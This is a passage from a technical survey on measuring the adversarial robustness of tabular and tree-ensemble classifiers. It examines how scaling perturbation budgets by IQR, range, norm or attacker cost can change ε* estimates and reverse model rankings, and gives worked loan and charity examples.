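An attack can also adjust the step as it runs. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents CAPGD, an attack designed for neural networks on tabular data. CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε and, at set checkpoints, halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Removing this rule raised the robust accuracy of the neural network TabNet on a dataset of intensive care patients from 10.2 to 42.3 percent, with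 the same model and budget.

A tester can catch the simpler failures by recording |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / (ε × sⱼ) for every column after an L∞ attack. If this ratio stays well below 1 on rows where the attack failed, the steps may have been too short or the scale may be missing.

### Attacks on tree ensembles

Tree ensembles need a different kind of search, but the scaled box suits them well because each leaf of a decision tree also corresponds to a box in the feature space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. A row lands in one leaf of every tree. The overlap of those leaves' boxes is itself a box, and the ensemble's prediction is constant within it. To find ε*, an attack has to find the closest such overlap with a wrong prediction.

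To calculate the distance to an overlap under an L∞ budget, the attack measures how far the row is from the nearest allowed value in each column, divides by sⱼ, and takes the largest result. The scale can therefore change which overlap is closest. Suppose an ensemble approves applicants who are over 40 with more than $15,000, and also anyone over 42. For the 34-year-old with $12,400, the first region is 2,600 away in raw units and the second is 8 away. With IQRs of 20 years and $10,000, the distances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the first region is closer.

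The number of possible overlaps between leaf boxes grows exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues showed that finding the closest misclassified overlap is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and gave an exact method using mixed-integer linear programming. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives a faster approximate method. It starts from any misclassified row and lists the leaf that row reaches in each tree. It then tries changing one leaf at a time, keeps the combinations whose boxes overlap and whose prediction is wrong, and moves to the one closest to the row being attacked. It stops when no single change gets closer to that row.

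Other attacks only query the model and observe its outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on a large boosted ensemble that classifies handwritten digits:

| Attack | Seconds per example | L∞ change relative to the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 375 | 1 |
| Leaf search | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| Cube (queries) | 4.42 | 4 |
| HopSkipJump (queries) | 1.8 | 8.36 |
| SignOPT (queries) | 3.7 | 13.93 |

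The errors are as large as those from a badly chosen scale. A tester who used HopSkipJump on this ensemble would overestimate ε* by a factor of eight.

Such errors can also distort a comparison, because they differ between models. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary and robust boosted ensembles on cod-rna, a table with eight features. A query attack needed an average L∞ change of 0.053 against the ordinary ensemble and 0.062 against the robust one, a difference of 16 percent. The exact method needed 0.034 and 0.054, a difference of 59 percent. The query attack hid most of the improvement because it overestimated the required change more for the ordinary ensemble than for the robust one.

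A more basic problem for some query attacks on trees is that the loss doesn't change inside a leaf. ZOO estimates gradients by changing each feature slightly and measuring the change in loss, so it finds no gradient there. Against XGBoost on phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarev found a Robustness Index of 0.980 with ZOO, almost the same as the accuracy without an attack. Giving ZOO more queries made no difference on this dataset. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss, lowered the index to 0.362.

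A simpler query attack, modeled on SimBA, had tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval, so it could miss a harmful region in the middle. Zaro's search also takes the thresholds inside the interval directly from the model and tries values just below and above them, up to 24 per feature. At ε = 0.2, the random forest still detected 99.7 percent of attacks, compared with 99.8 percent under the simpler search. An exact search confirmed the results for both tree ensembles, so weak attacks do not explain their high scores in this case.

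The same per-feature limits can also be used in training. Chen and colleagues choose each split in a tree by its performance after an attacker has moved the rows near the threshold to whichever side does the most harm. In a boosted ensemble, checking every combination of moves would take too long, so they consider four cases: no rows move, all nearby rows move left, all move right, or the nearby rows on each side swap. They rescale every feature to between 0 and 1 and use one ε, which amounts to scaling the budget by range. They note that separate limits ε₁ to ε_d could be set for the d features instead, without rescaling. For a spread-scaled budget, εⱼ would be ε × sⱼ.

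The choice of scale would matter in skewed columns. If a tree splits the log-normal column at its median, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 ranges can move about 96 percent of the rows onto or across the threshold, compared with about 12 percent for a budget of 0.1 IQRs. A tree trained against the range-scaled budget may avoid this column altogether, and would give up accuracy to resist changes that an IQR-scaled test never makes.

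### Whole numbers, fixed columns and linked features

The box contains many rows that could never exist. Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules for valid rows into four types: features the attacker can't change, upper and lower bounds, whole-number or categorical values, and relationships between features. The clipping step enforces the bounds. For a feature the attacker can't change, the tester can set sⱼ to zero in the PGD formulas, but must leave that column out of any calculation that divides by sⱼ.

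A whole-number feature can get stuck if the attack rounds after every step. Suppose the number of dependants has an IQR of 2 and α is 0.1. Each step moves the value by 0.2 and rounding moves it back, so the feature never changes. The attack can avoid this by applying the steps to an unrounded copy and rounding only when it tests a row on the model. Rounding towards the original value also keeps the change within the budget.

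A model usually receives a categorical feature as one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. As *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out, changing the category always moves the input by the same large L2 distance, while numeric features can change by tiny amounts. That distance is √2, or about 1.41, if the columns keep their values of 0 and 1. An L2 budget of 0.5 would then rule out every change of category, even when the threat model allows it.

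Relationships between features are the hardest constraints to enforce. In a table of web addresses, for instance, the host name can't be longer than the full address. An earlier attack, CPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss when a row breaks such a rule, so the gradient pushes the row towards satisfying it. CAPGD keeps the penalty and adds a repair after every step, which recalculates any feature that a rule defines exactly in terms of others. CAPGD also starts once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. On phishing data, CPGD cut the robust accuracy of TabTransformer, another neural network, from 93.6 to 91.9 percent, and CAPGD cut it to 10.9 percent.

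The repair mattered only on credit data, where some relationships are nonlinear. Removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy there from 6.3 to 30.4 percent. On botnet traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD found no successful attack on any of the five models, yet a genetic search called MOEVA reduced TabNet's robust accuracy from 96.1 percent to zero. For another network, RLN, raising ε from 0.5 to 5 left robust accuracy at 94 percent, but running ten times as many rounds of genetic search reduced it to zero. RLN had therefore appeared robust because the search was too short.

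The tester also has to decide whether recalculated features have limits of their own, and apply the same decision to every model. Suppose an applicant has $10,000 of debt and an income of $50,000, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 0.2. If the budget allows debt to change by up to $2,000 and income by up to $5,000 in either direction, the ratio can range from 0.145 to 0.267. But if the ratio has an IQR of 0.1 and ε is 0.2, its own limits are 0.18 and 0.22. Enforcing those limits would rule out many of the changes the budget allows in debt and income. Whichever the tester chooses, a repair can push a row outside the budget, so Simonetto and colleagues check the distance, the prediction and the rules again before they count a success.

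Some tools correct the row only after the attack has finished. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from the data, such as which values never occur together, and uses a logic solver to change each finished row so that it obeys them. Its attack respects feature types and is designed to change few features, which leaves fewer violations to correct. Earlier work had suggested that such rules make attacks much harder, with success rates of at most 60 percent. CaFA's attack reached 87.6 percent under the same kind of rules, so much of the apparent protection came from weak attacks.

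Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much a simple correction to an attack's output can change the result. Their tool, AURORA, rounds values that should be whole numbers and, for each categorical feature, sets the column with the highest value to 1 and the rest to 0. They attacked a CatBoost tree ensemble with two numeric and two categorical features, using 1,000 rows of network traffic. The HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8 percent of the predictions without corrections and 42.9 percent with them. Many of the uncorrected rows were invalid, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

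The lower figure still doesn't measure the model's robustness to valid changes, because the correction may have undone attacks that would have succeeded with a better search. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2 percent of the predictions, and its typical distance from the original rows was about half that of the corrected HopSkipJump attack.

AURORA also reduces the weight of attacks that move too far, but its threshold doesn't depend on spread. The threshold is the sum of the absolute values of the numeric columns' medians, plus 2 for each categorical feature. Unlike the median absolute deviation, this sum changes if someone adds a constant to a numeric column. In the CatBoost test, the threshold was about 4.03, of which 4 came from the two categorical features.

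With this adjustment, the uncorrected HopSkipJump attack's rate falls from 81.8 to 0.12 percent. The model's worst-case robustness score is then 73 out of 100 under the uncorrected attacks but 13 under A2PM and the corrected attacks. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake the higher score for real robustness. AURORA does not yet check relationships between numeric features, so an impossible row can still pass all of its tests.

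## Testing whether the scaling changes the ranking of models

Even with a perfect search for the smallest harmful change, the measured size of that change depends on the scale the tester chose. Switching from IQRs to ranges alters some models' ε* far more than others', so it can change how the models rank. No published study appears to have ranked the same tabular models under both IQR scaling and another scale, so nobody knows how often the ranking changes in practice, though simple algebra shows when it can.

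### A reversal on one row

Suppose a charity gives grants to younger people with little money, and is comparing two simple models for sorting applications. Model A accepts anyone under 45. Model B accepts anyone with less than $3,000 in the bank. An applicant of 55 with $5,000 doesn't qualify, and both models reject the application. To be accepted, the applicant would have to understate their age by just over 10 years under model A, or hide just over $2,000 under model B.

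Nobody can compare 10 years with $2,000 without first dividing each by a scale. This makes ε* equal to 10 / s_age for model A and 2,000 / s_balance for model B:

| Measure of spread | Age | Balance | ε* for A | ε* for B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 10 years | $800 | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |
| IQR | 20 years | $2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Standard deviation | 15 years | $4,000 | 0.67 | 0.5 | A |
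| Range | 70 years | $100,000 | 0.143 | 0.02 | A |

The models, the applicant and the required changes are the same in every line. The scale only determines how many dollars count as much as one year, and model A looks more robust whenever that amount is more than $200. Scaling by IQR sets it at $100, which makes model A look less robust, but scaling by range sets it at about $1,430, which reverses the ranking. The amounts differ because a few rich applicants stretch the range of balances to 50 times the IQR, while the range of ages is only 3.5 times the IQR.

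### Linear models

For a linear model, one can work out the effect of every possible scale at once. Let the score be f(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, with the decision changing at zero. If the attacker may move feature j by at most ε × sⱼ, they can shift the score by at most ε × Σⱼ |wⱼ|sⱼ. The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is therefore

ε* = |f(x)| / Σⱼ |wⱼ|sⱼ

This applies to rows that the model classifies correctly, as long as limits on valid values don't restrict the perturbation. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves the unscaled version for every common norm. Replacing wⱼ with wⱼsⱼ in that result gives the scaled version.

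Taking the reciprocal shows what each feature contributes:

1 / ε* = Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ, where rⱼ = |wⱼ| / |f(x)|

Here 1 / rⱼ is how far feature j alone would have to move to change the decision. Model A is at least as robust as model B on a row under every scaling exactly when A's rⱼ is no larger than B's for every feature. In that case, A's sum can't exceed B's for any positive scales. If A's rⱼ is larger for some feature, the tester can make A less robust than B by increasing that feature's scale until its term dominates both sums.

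The bank's model from the earlier loan example would change its decision if the applicant were 16.4 years older or had a balance $4,100 higher. Suppose a rival linear model needs either 24 years or $3,000. Neither model is more robust under every scaling, because the rival is harder to fool through age and easier to fool through the balance. With IQRs of 20 years and $10,000, ε* is 0.273 for the bank's model and 0.24 for the rival. If the balance is scaled by $3,000 instead, the values are 0.51 and 0.55, which reverses the ranking. The two models tie when one year counts as much as about $216. Reporting this figure lets readers judge how far the scaling would have to change to alter the ranking.

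Other models have no such formula, but a similar condition is sufficient. Model A is at least as robust as model B under every scaling if, for each change that fools A, some change that moves no column further also fools B. Neither of the charity's models meets this condition relative to the other, because neither uses the column that the other uses.

### A bound for any model

A tester who has results under one scale can sometimes rule out a reversal under another without running a new attack. Let s be the old scale and t the new one, and suppose that tⱼ / sⱼ lies between c and C for every feature. Under an L∞ budget, the size of a change is its largest value of |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ. Switching to t divides each of these values by something between c and C, so for every model

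ε*(old) / C ≤ ε*(new) ≤ ε*(old) / c

Suppose A's old ε* is at least C / c times B's. A's new value is at least its old value divided by C, and B's new value is at most its old value divided by c, so A's new value is still at least B's. This holds for any type of model and for L2 budgets, provided the rules about valid rows stay the same.

In the charity example, the range divided by the IQR is 3.5 for age and 50 for balance, so C / c is 14.3. Under range scaling, A's ε* is 7.1 times B's. This is less than 14.3, so switching to IQRs could reverse the order, and it does. If model B's cut-off were $4,500 instead of $3,000, A's ε* would be 28.6 times B's under range scaling. This is more than 14.3, so A would have to stay ahead after the switch.

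The ratio C / c also shows which switches are risky. For the table described earlier, with one normal and one log-normal column and 10,000 rows, moving from the IQR to another measure gives these values:

| New measure | C / c |
|---|---|
| MAD | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 |
| Range | 5.5 |

On this table, replacing the IQR with the MAD can't reverse the ranking of two models unless their ε* values are within a factor of 1.2 of each other. In a wide table, a single unusual column can make C / c very large, so the tester should leave out any columns that neither model uses. A column with an IQR of zero makes the bound useless unless the tester deals with it first.

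Scales based on something other than spread can differ even more. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, describe an attack called LowProFool, which weights each change by the strength of the feature's correlation with the label, so it penalizes changes to informative features more. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* proposes the opposite for training robust models, allowing larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the label. If two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, LowProFool lets the weaker one move three times as far for the same penalty, while the training method lets the stronger one move three times as far, so C / c is 9.

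The same inequality applies to robust accuracy over a whole test set. A model's robust accuracy at ε under the new scale lies between its robust accuracy at C × ε and at c × ε under the old one. If model A's lower limit is above model B's upper limit, A will still have higher robust accuracy than B at that budget.

### When ε* is only an estimate

The dominance condition and the C / c bound both assume exact values of ε*, but an attack gives only an upper bound. If the search overestimates A's ε* by a factor of three, a measured ratio of 15 between A and B may actually be 5, which is too small to rule out a reversal when C / c is 14.3. To be certain that A is ahead, the tester needs a lower bound on A's ε* and an upper bound on B's.

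Exact values are also available for some nonlinear models. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) studies ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump uses one feature, so the ensemble's score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. For a given L∞ budget, the method finds the worst value of each feature independently by checking the stretches between thresholds inside its allowed interval. A scale vector changes only the lengths of those intervals. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) gives an exact method for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training row. For each training row of a different class, the method computes the smallest change that would bring the test row closer to that training row than to any row of the correct class, then takes the smallest of these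 changes.

For ensembles of deeper trees, exact search is slow in the worst case, but Andriushchenko and Hein give a fast lower bound. They take the most harmful leaf reachable within the budget in each tree and add up the results. Reaching those leaves may require incompatible changes to the row, so the true worst case may be milder than this total but can't be worse. If the total still gives the right answer, the model is provably robust on that row at that ε. Repeating the check at larger budgets gives a lower bound on ε*, which the tester can compare with the upper bound from an attack.

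### Models that are most sensitive to the scale

When a tester changes the scale, ε* changes most for models that rely on heavy-tailed columns, such as balances or transaction amounts. In a linear model, a feature's share of the sum Σⱼ |wⱼ|sⱼ measures this reliance. In the loan example, the balance accounts for two thirds of the sum, so doubling its scale raises the sum by two thirds and cuts ε* by 40 percent. If two linear models have the same shares, any change of scale multiplies ε* by the same factor for both, so their order stays the same. The ranking can change when one model relies on a heavy-tailed column and the other doesn't.

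For tree models, the location of the thresholds also affects how many rows change sides. The following table gives the share of rows that an attacker could move onto or across a single threshold in the normal and log-normal columns:

| Column and threshold | Budget of 0.1 IQRs | Budget of 0.02 ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, at the median | 11% | 12% |
| Log-normal, at the median | 12% | 73% |
| Log-normal, at the 95th percentile | 0.6% | 4% |

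The two budgets are almost the same for the normal column. Under the IQR budget, a tree that splits the normal column at its median looks about as robust as one that splits the log-normal column at its median. Under the range budget, the tree that uses the log-normal column is vulnerable on six times as many rows as the other tree. Switching from the IQR budget to the range budget makes far fewer additional rows vulnerable if the log-normal split is in the sparse upper tail, because few rows are near that threshold.

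Trees usually choose thresholds between neighbouring values in the training data, most of which lie in the dense part of a column. A linear model fitted to raw balances may give each dollar a small weight, because otherwise the largest balances would dominate its scores. The scale might therefore matter most when comparing trees with linear models or neural networks. This is a prediction from how the models work, and the reverse could hold on a table where the linear model relies more on the heavy-tailed column.

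### Changing the norm instead of the scale

Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of models even if the scaling stays fixed. Besides L∞ and L2, testers use L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of columns that change).

Suppose two linear models each give a row a score of 1, and the table has 25 columns, each already divided by its scale. The concentrated model has a weight of 2 on a single column. The diffuse model has a weight of 0.2 on all 25. To find ε*, one divides the score by the sum of the weights for L∞, by the square root of the sum of their squares for L2, and by the largest weight for L1:

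| Norm | ε* for the concentrated model | ε* for the diffuse model |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Each column has little influence on the diffuse model, so the model resists a large change in a few columns but is vulnerable to small changes in many, because they add up.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that for a single linear model, changing the norm multiplies every row's ε* by the same number, so a plot of robust accuracy against ε stretches or compresses but keeps its shape. That number depends on the model's weights, so two models' curves can stretch by different amounts. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under L2 but not under L∞.

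With a curved decision boundary, the shape of the robustness curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues place points on both sides of a parabola, all at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The model is perfectly robust on these points until the L2 budget reaches 1, when it becomes completely vulnerable. Under L1 or L∞, the points are at varying distances from the parabola, so the model fails on them at different budgets.

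These effects have a limit, similar to C / c. In a table with d columns, the L2 size of a change is between 1 and √d times its L∞ size. Switching between L2 and L∞ therefore can't reverse the ranking of two models whose ε* values differ by a factor of √d or more, which is 5 for 25 columns. For L1 and L∞, the factor is d, or 25. The concentrated model's ε* is 2.5 times the diffuse model's under L∞, so a reversal was possible under either L1 or L2.

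Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, tested seven image networks on 100 images, once with an attack that changes a few pixels by any amount (L0) and once with an attack that changes every pixel slightly (L∞). They combined each network's results over many budgets into one score, where higher means more robust. CapsNet scored highest in the L0 test, with 2,493 against 1,123.5 for the runner-up, AllConv. In the L∞ test, AllConv scored highest with 849, and CapsNet came fourth with 404.5. The other six networks finished in the same order in both tests.

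Similar overall results can hide differences between rows. At the largest of the four main budgets, the two attacks' success rates on ResNet were within about 2 percentage points of each other, but about 17 percent of the images were vulnerable to only one attack. Both attacks were heuristic searches, so some of the differences may reflect how well each search worked. A table also has far fewer columns than an image has pixels, so the norm can make less difference.

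### A procedure for checking a ranking

The tester should fix everything except the scale: the trained models, the test rows, the rules for valid rows and the norm. In *FraudBench*, for example, discarding invalid rows after the attack was enough to reverse the order of three models on one dataset at the same ε. For each scale, the tester should list the allowed change in every column in its original units. In the charity example, ε = 0.2 allows changes of 4 years and $400 when scaled by IQR, but 14 years and $20,000 when scaled by range, so the two tests are not equally severe.

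Next, the tester runs the attacks at many values of ε under at least two scales. The IQR and the range make a useful pair because they treat heavy tails very differently, and adding the standard deviation shows whether a less extreme change of scale has the same effect. The tester needs many values of ε because a ranking can change with the size of the budget alone. For example, doubling every sⱼ at a fixed ε keeps the ratios between the columns the same, but may reorder the models because the attacker can change each feature more. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* deals with a similar problem by choosing ε separately for each scale, so that the changes have about the same average L2 size.

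Risse and colleagues compare four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and show that the ranking depends on the budget. The network trained on attacked images had the lowest error at an L∞ budget of 1/255, at 38 percent, but the highest at 8/255, at 92 percent. They also prove that testing a handful of budgets can't establish in general which model is more robust. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

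*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that varying an L2 budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. It proposes ranking models by how far each one's curve falls below the best result at each ε, added up over all budgets. The tester no longer has to choose one ε, but still has to choose a scale. In the charity example, model B would score better under IQRs and model A under ranges.

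Djilani and colleagues also found that ε strongly affects robust accuracy on tabular data. More rounds of genetic search mattered mainly on one dataset of web addresses and for XGBoost and the random forest. If the order of the models reverses, the tester should repeat the comparison with a stronger attack before attributing the reversal to the scaling. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 image models and found almost no correlation between the share of images that survived a ten-step attack and the drop in that share after 200 steps. One model fell from 60.1 to 8.4 percent, while another lost only 2 points.

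The tester can then plot the distribution of ε* for each model as a robust accuracy curve, with a separate plot for each scale, to show whether and where the models' curves cross. For some rows, the tester will know only that no attack succeeded up to the largest budget, so a median is safer than a mean. It also helps to count the rows on which each pair of models changes order between scales, using only rows that both classify correctly, so that a difference in ordinary accuracy isn't mistaken for a difference in robustness.

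Testers often use Spearman's rank correlation to summarise how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For Kotyan and Vargas's seven networks, the correlation between the L0 and L∞ scores is 0.79, even though a different network ranks first under each. With only four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Testers should therefore list the pairs that changed places as well as reporting the correlation.

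*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranks image models by a score that combines adversarial robustness with other qualities. Switching between two robustness tests substantially changed this ranking, even though the tests had a rank correlation of 0.64. Average robustness fell from 0.2 to 0.04 under the stronger attack, and the few models that still did well gained a huge advantage in the combined score. If nearly every model fails at a chosen budget, differences among the rest may mean little, and the tester should also try smaller budgets.

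Some apparent reversals will be due to chance. Suppose a test has 142 rows, and at some budget model A withstands the attack on 12 rows where model B fails, while B withstands it on 5 where A fails. A's robust accuracy is 4.9 points higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 10.6 points. If B is slightly ahead under another scale, the two results may not conflict. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw rows at random with replacement a thousand times, each time using the same draw for every model and scale and recomputing the rankings. The share of draws in which the order reverses between scales indicates how stable the finding is. Training each model several times from different random seeds will show how much of the variation comes from training.

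Treating related models as independent can also make a rank correlation look more certain than it is. Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of models to estimate the uncertainty of one correlation, which was 0.81 with an interval from 0.42 to 0.95. In a tabular comparison with three versions of XGBoost, the same method would resample those versions as one family.

Finally, the tester can look for the columns responsible for a reversal. Only the relative scales matter, so the tester first divides the new scales by a typical ratio of new to old. For example, if the range is about 5.6 times the IQR in most columns but 50 times the IQR for balance, dividing all the ranges by 5.6 leaves most columns close to their old scales and makes the scale for balance about nine times its old value. The tester then restores the old scale for one column at a time and checks whether the old order returns.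 If two columns have similar effects, restoring only one may not bring back the old order, so the tester can also restore columns in pairs.

In a table with only two columns, such as the charity's, this method can't single out one of them, because only the ratio between their scales affects the models' ranking. The tester can still report the ratio at which the models tie, which is $200 per year for the charity.

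## Deciding between a uniform norm, spread scaling and attacker cost

When two scales rank the same models differently, as they did for the charity, which ranking to believe depends on what the tester wants the budget to represent. The tester can't decide this from the data. The budget could represent errors in the records, changes a reviewer would miss, or changes an attacker has the resources to make, and each leads to different limits on the columns.

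### What the budget represents

Suppose a lender's table includes the three columns below. The prices are rough estimates from *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* for a dataset of home-loan applications, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Column | IQR | Error in the records | Change a reviewer would miss | Price of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $30,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $1 per dollar added |
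| Years in current job | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100 for any change |
| Hour of application | 5 | 0 | any | $0.10 for any change |

A year in the job counts as much as $3,750 of income when changes are scaled by IQR, $400 when scaled by recording error, and $2,000 when scaled by what a reviewer would miss. Attacker cost gives no fixed rate, because an attacker can spend $100 to add either $100 of income or any number of years in the job.

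If the budget represents measurement error, each column's scale should be the typical size of its errors. A tester can estimate this by measuring the same cases twice or by checking a sample of records against the original documents. The IQR is a good substitute only if the typical error is about the same share of the IQR in every column. Here it is 0.7 percent for income and 6 percent for years in the job.

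An adversarial test is also harsher than a test with ordinary errors, because the attacker pushes every column in the most harmful direction at once. In a linear model with 25 equally influential columns, the worst case shifts the score by 25 times one column's contribution, while independent random errors typically shift it by about five times that contribution. The adversarial test can show whether errors of a given size could ever change a decision. To estimate how often they do, the tester should add random noise instead.

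If the limits are meant to keep changes unnoticed, they should be based on what the people who review the records can detect. A tester could mix altered loan applications with genuine ones, ask loan officers to pick out the altered ones, and set each column's limit at the largest change they detect no better than by guessing. To limit changes to what an attacker can afford, the tester needs the price of each change and a cap on total spending.

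Often the tester has none of this information. The budget then defines a stress test, and the IQR or the standard deviation is a reasonable convention for scaling it. The results show how models react to changes of a certain statistical size, and the tester shouldn't present them as evidence of resistance to a real attacker.

### One ε for every normalised column

The simplest practice is to normalise the columns and apply one ε to all of them, as FraudBench does with its budget of 0.1. Testers don't need to know what the columns mean, and anyone with the same data and preprocessing can repeat the test exactly. Testers also have less opportunity to adjust the limits on individual columns until a favoured model wins. Standard attack software works without changes, as do methods for computing certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget can alter the model's prediction for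 a row.

Normalising the columns already sets a scale for the perturbation budget. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* that they standardise their inputs, so their "uniform" budget, like Scholten's, is proportional to each column's standard deviation. A tester who prefers a uniform norm therefore has to justify the divisor used to normalise each column, as they would a scale vector.

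Certificates don't favour the uniform norm either, because testers can adapt them. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* does this for two methods. One calculates a lower bound on how far the correct class stays ahead of another class, and subtracts a penalty for the attacker's budget. With a scaled L∞ budget, the penalty is

ε × Σⱼ sⱼ|vⱼ|

where vⱼ measures the influence of feature j and comes from a backward pass through the network. In a linear model, vⱼ is simply the weight, so this is the same sum that determines ε*. The other method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a row and takes the most common answer. To adapt it, the tester adds more noise to the columns with larger limits.

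Spread scaling keeps most of the advantages of a uniform norm and makes the divisor explicit. An IQR budget doesn't depend on units, and a few extreme rows hardly affect it. It can also be computed from the table alone, which matters because public datasets often come with little background. He and colleagues left a published attack out of their experiments because it requires domain constraints that weren't available for their datasets. Missing background also makes attacker costs hard to estimate. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* drops three columns from a Twitter bot dataset because the researchers couldn't work out how an attacker's actions would change those columns without the original tweets.

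### Training with budgets shaped by the data

A tester can also derive a budget from a table without setting equal limits in standard deviations. Erdemir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of two features. Training a network with a limit of 0.5 in both directions leaves it poorly protected along the vertical axis. A limit of 0.8 in both directions makes the permitted changes for opposite classes overlap along the horizontal axis, which reduces accuracy on unperturbed data. Limits of 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically avoid both problems.

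They then trained small neural networks on altered rows from malware, credit and spam datasets, using several ways of shaping the budget:

- Correlation: features that correlate more strongly with the label may move further.
- Importance: features with larger Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output, may move further.
- Mahalanobis distance: the size of a change takes account of correlations between features, estimated from all training rows or from benign rows only.
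- Expert mask: for Windows malware, the only features that may change are those affected by padding a file with extra bytes.

They chose ε for each budget so that the average L2 size of the changes was about the same across budgets. They then tested the networks on examples from other attacks, such as padded malware files and false credit applications. The table gives the percentage of these examples that the networks still detected, and the column for data-shaped budgets shows the range from the worst of those budgets to the best.

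| Dataset | Average change | No adversarial training | Uniform | Data-shaped | Expert mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 1 | 73.0 | 83.3 | 85.4–85.9 | 86.7 |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 88.6–89.7 | 95.8 |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 | – |
| Credit | 0.5 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 69.2–69.8 | – |
| Spam | 0.3 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 65.0–69.4 | – |
| Spam | 0.7 | 17.5 | 89.6 | 89.1–90.7 | – |

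The data-shaped budgets usually did better than the uniform one, but the margin varied a lot. On the credit data, the test had only 155 altered applications, so a gain of 1.8 points is about three applications. According to the main paper, non-uniform budgets beat the uniform one at every size on the spam data, but in the supplement one of them falls half a point behind it at an average change of 0.7. The PDF malware results cover only the Mahalanobis budget based on benign files.

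The expert mask was much more effective than any data-shaped budget when the changes were large. It reflects which features this type of attack affects, which no column statistic provides. The researchers made the Windows examples in advance, some against an adversarially trained network, rather than attacking each finished network. A network might detect these examples and still fail against an attack designed for it.

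These experiments compare standard-deviation scaling with budgets based on correlation and importance, but they don't test IQR scaling. They also compare only ways of training one type of network, so they can't show how a scale affects the ranking of different models. After standardisation every feature has the same variance, so the Mahalanobis budget based on all training rows differs from the uniform one only in accounting for correlations. On the spam data, at an average change of 0.3, it raised detection from 58.3 to 69.4 percent. An IQR budget would miss this benefit because it treats each column separately.

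### Pricing the changes

As with ages in DiCE, a wide spread of incomes doesn't make it easier for any one applicant to earn more. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* limits the attacker's total cost instead, adding up the cost of changing each feature:

c(x, x′) = Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ)

The formula works for categories as well as numbers.

Suppose two models both reject someone who applied for a loan at 9 in the morning. The income model would approve the application if the applicant's income were $2,000 higher, and the hour model would approve it if it had arrived at 3 in the afternoon. With the IQRs in the lender's table, ε* is 2,000 / 30,000, or 0.067, for the income model and 6 / 5, or 1.2, for the hour model, so the hour model looks 18 times as robust. But at the prices in the same table, fooling the income model costs $2,000 and fooling the hour model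 costs 10 cents. A forged payslip might cost only $100 whatever figure it shows, but even then the income model would cost 1,000 times as much to fool.

If each column has a constant price of kⱼ dollars per unit, an attacker with B dollars can make any change for which

Σⱼ kⱼ|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ B

This is an L1 budget with sⱼ = 1 / kⱼ. Scaling an L1 budget by the IQR therefore means assuming that a change of one IQR has the same attacker cost in every column. An L∞ budget also ignores the total cost, so it counts changing 25 columns as no more costly than changing one.

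Prices often depend on the starting value. For credit scores between 0 and 1, the researchers model a scheme in which an applicant pays someone with a perfect score to share their credit history. Each payment of $10,000 halves the gap between the applicant's score and 1, so raising a score from x to x′ costs

10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the attacker the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. No single number sⱼ can represent these costs in the original units, but a tester can transform the column to log₂(1 − x), where equal distances have equal costs.

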